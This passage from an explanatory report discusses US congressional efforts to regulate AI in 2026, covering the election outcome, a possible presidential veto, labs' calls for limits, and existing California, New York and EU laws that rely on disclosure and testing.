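Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in mid-September that members of both houses of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. None had produced a binding federal rule for frontier labs by early December. The oil-spill law took 17 months to pass after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so four or five months of inaction does not mean that Congress has lost its chance to act.

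The November elections probably changed the prospects for a federal AI law more than the incidents did. Democrats will control both houses from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader said the party would make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, whom Stanton also interviewed, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law would need many Republican votes either way.

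AI labs say they will accept stricter limits than the law now imposes. On November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits, according to VandeHei and Allen. But companies that ask for limits in general may still fight the details of a bill, and those details determine whether a regulator can stop a training run or only learn about it afterwards.

Legislators sometimes act before an incident. California, New York and the EU all passed AI laws before July 2026, without a catastrophe to prompt them. Those laws rely mainly on disclosure, testing and reporting, though the EU's also lets the Commission take a model off the market. None of the three grants an explicit power to block training or internal use, and even after the incidents that power is still only a proposal.
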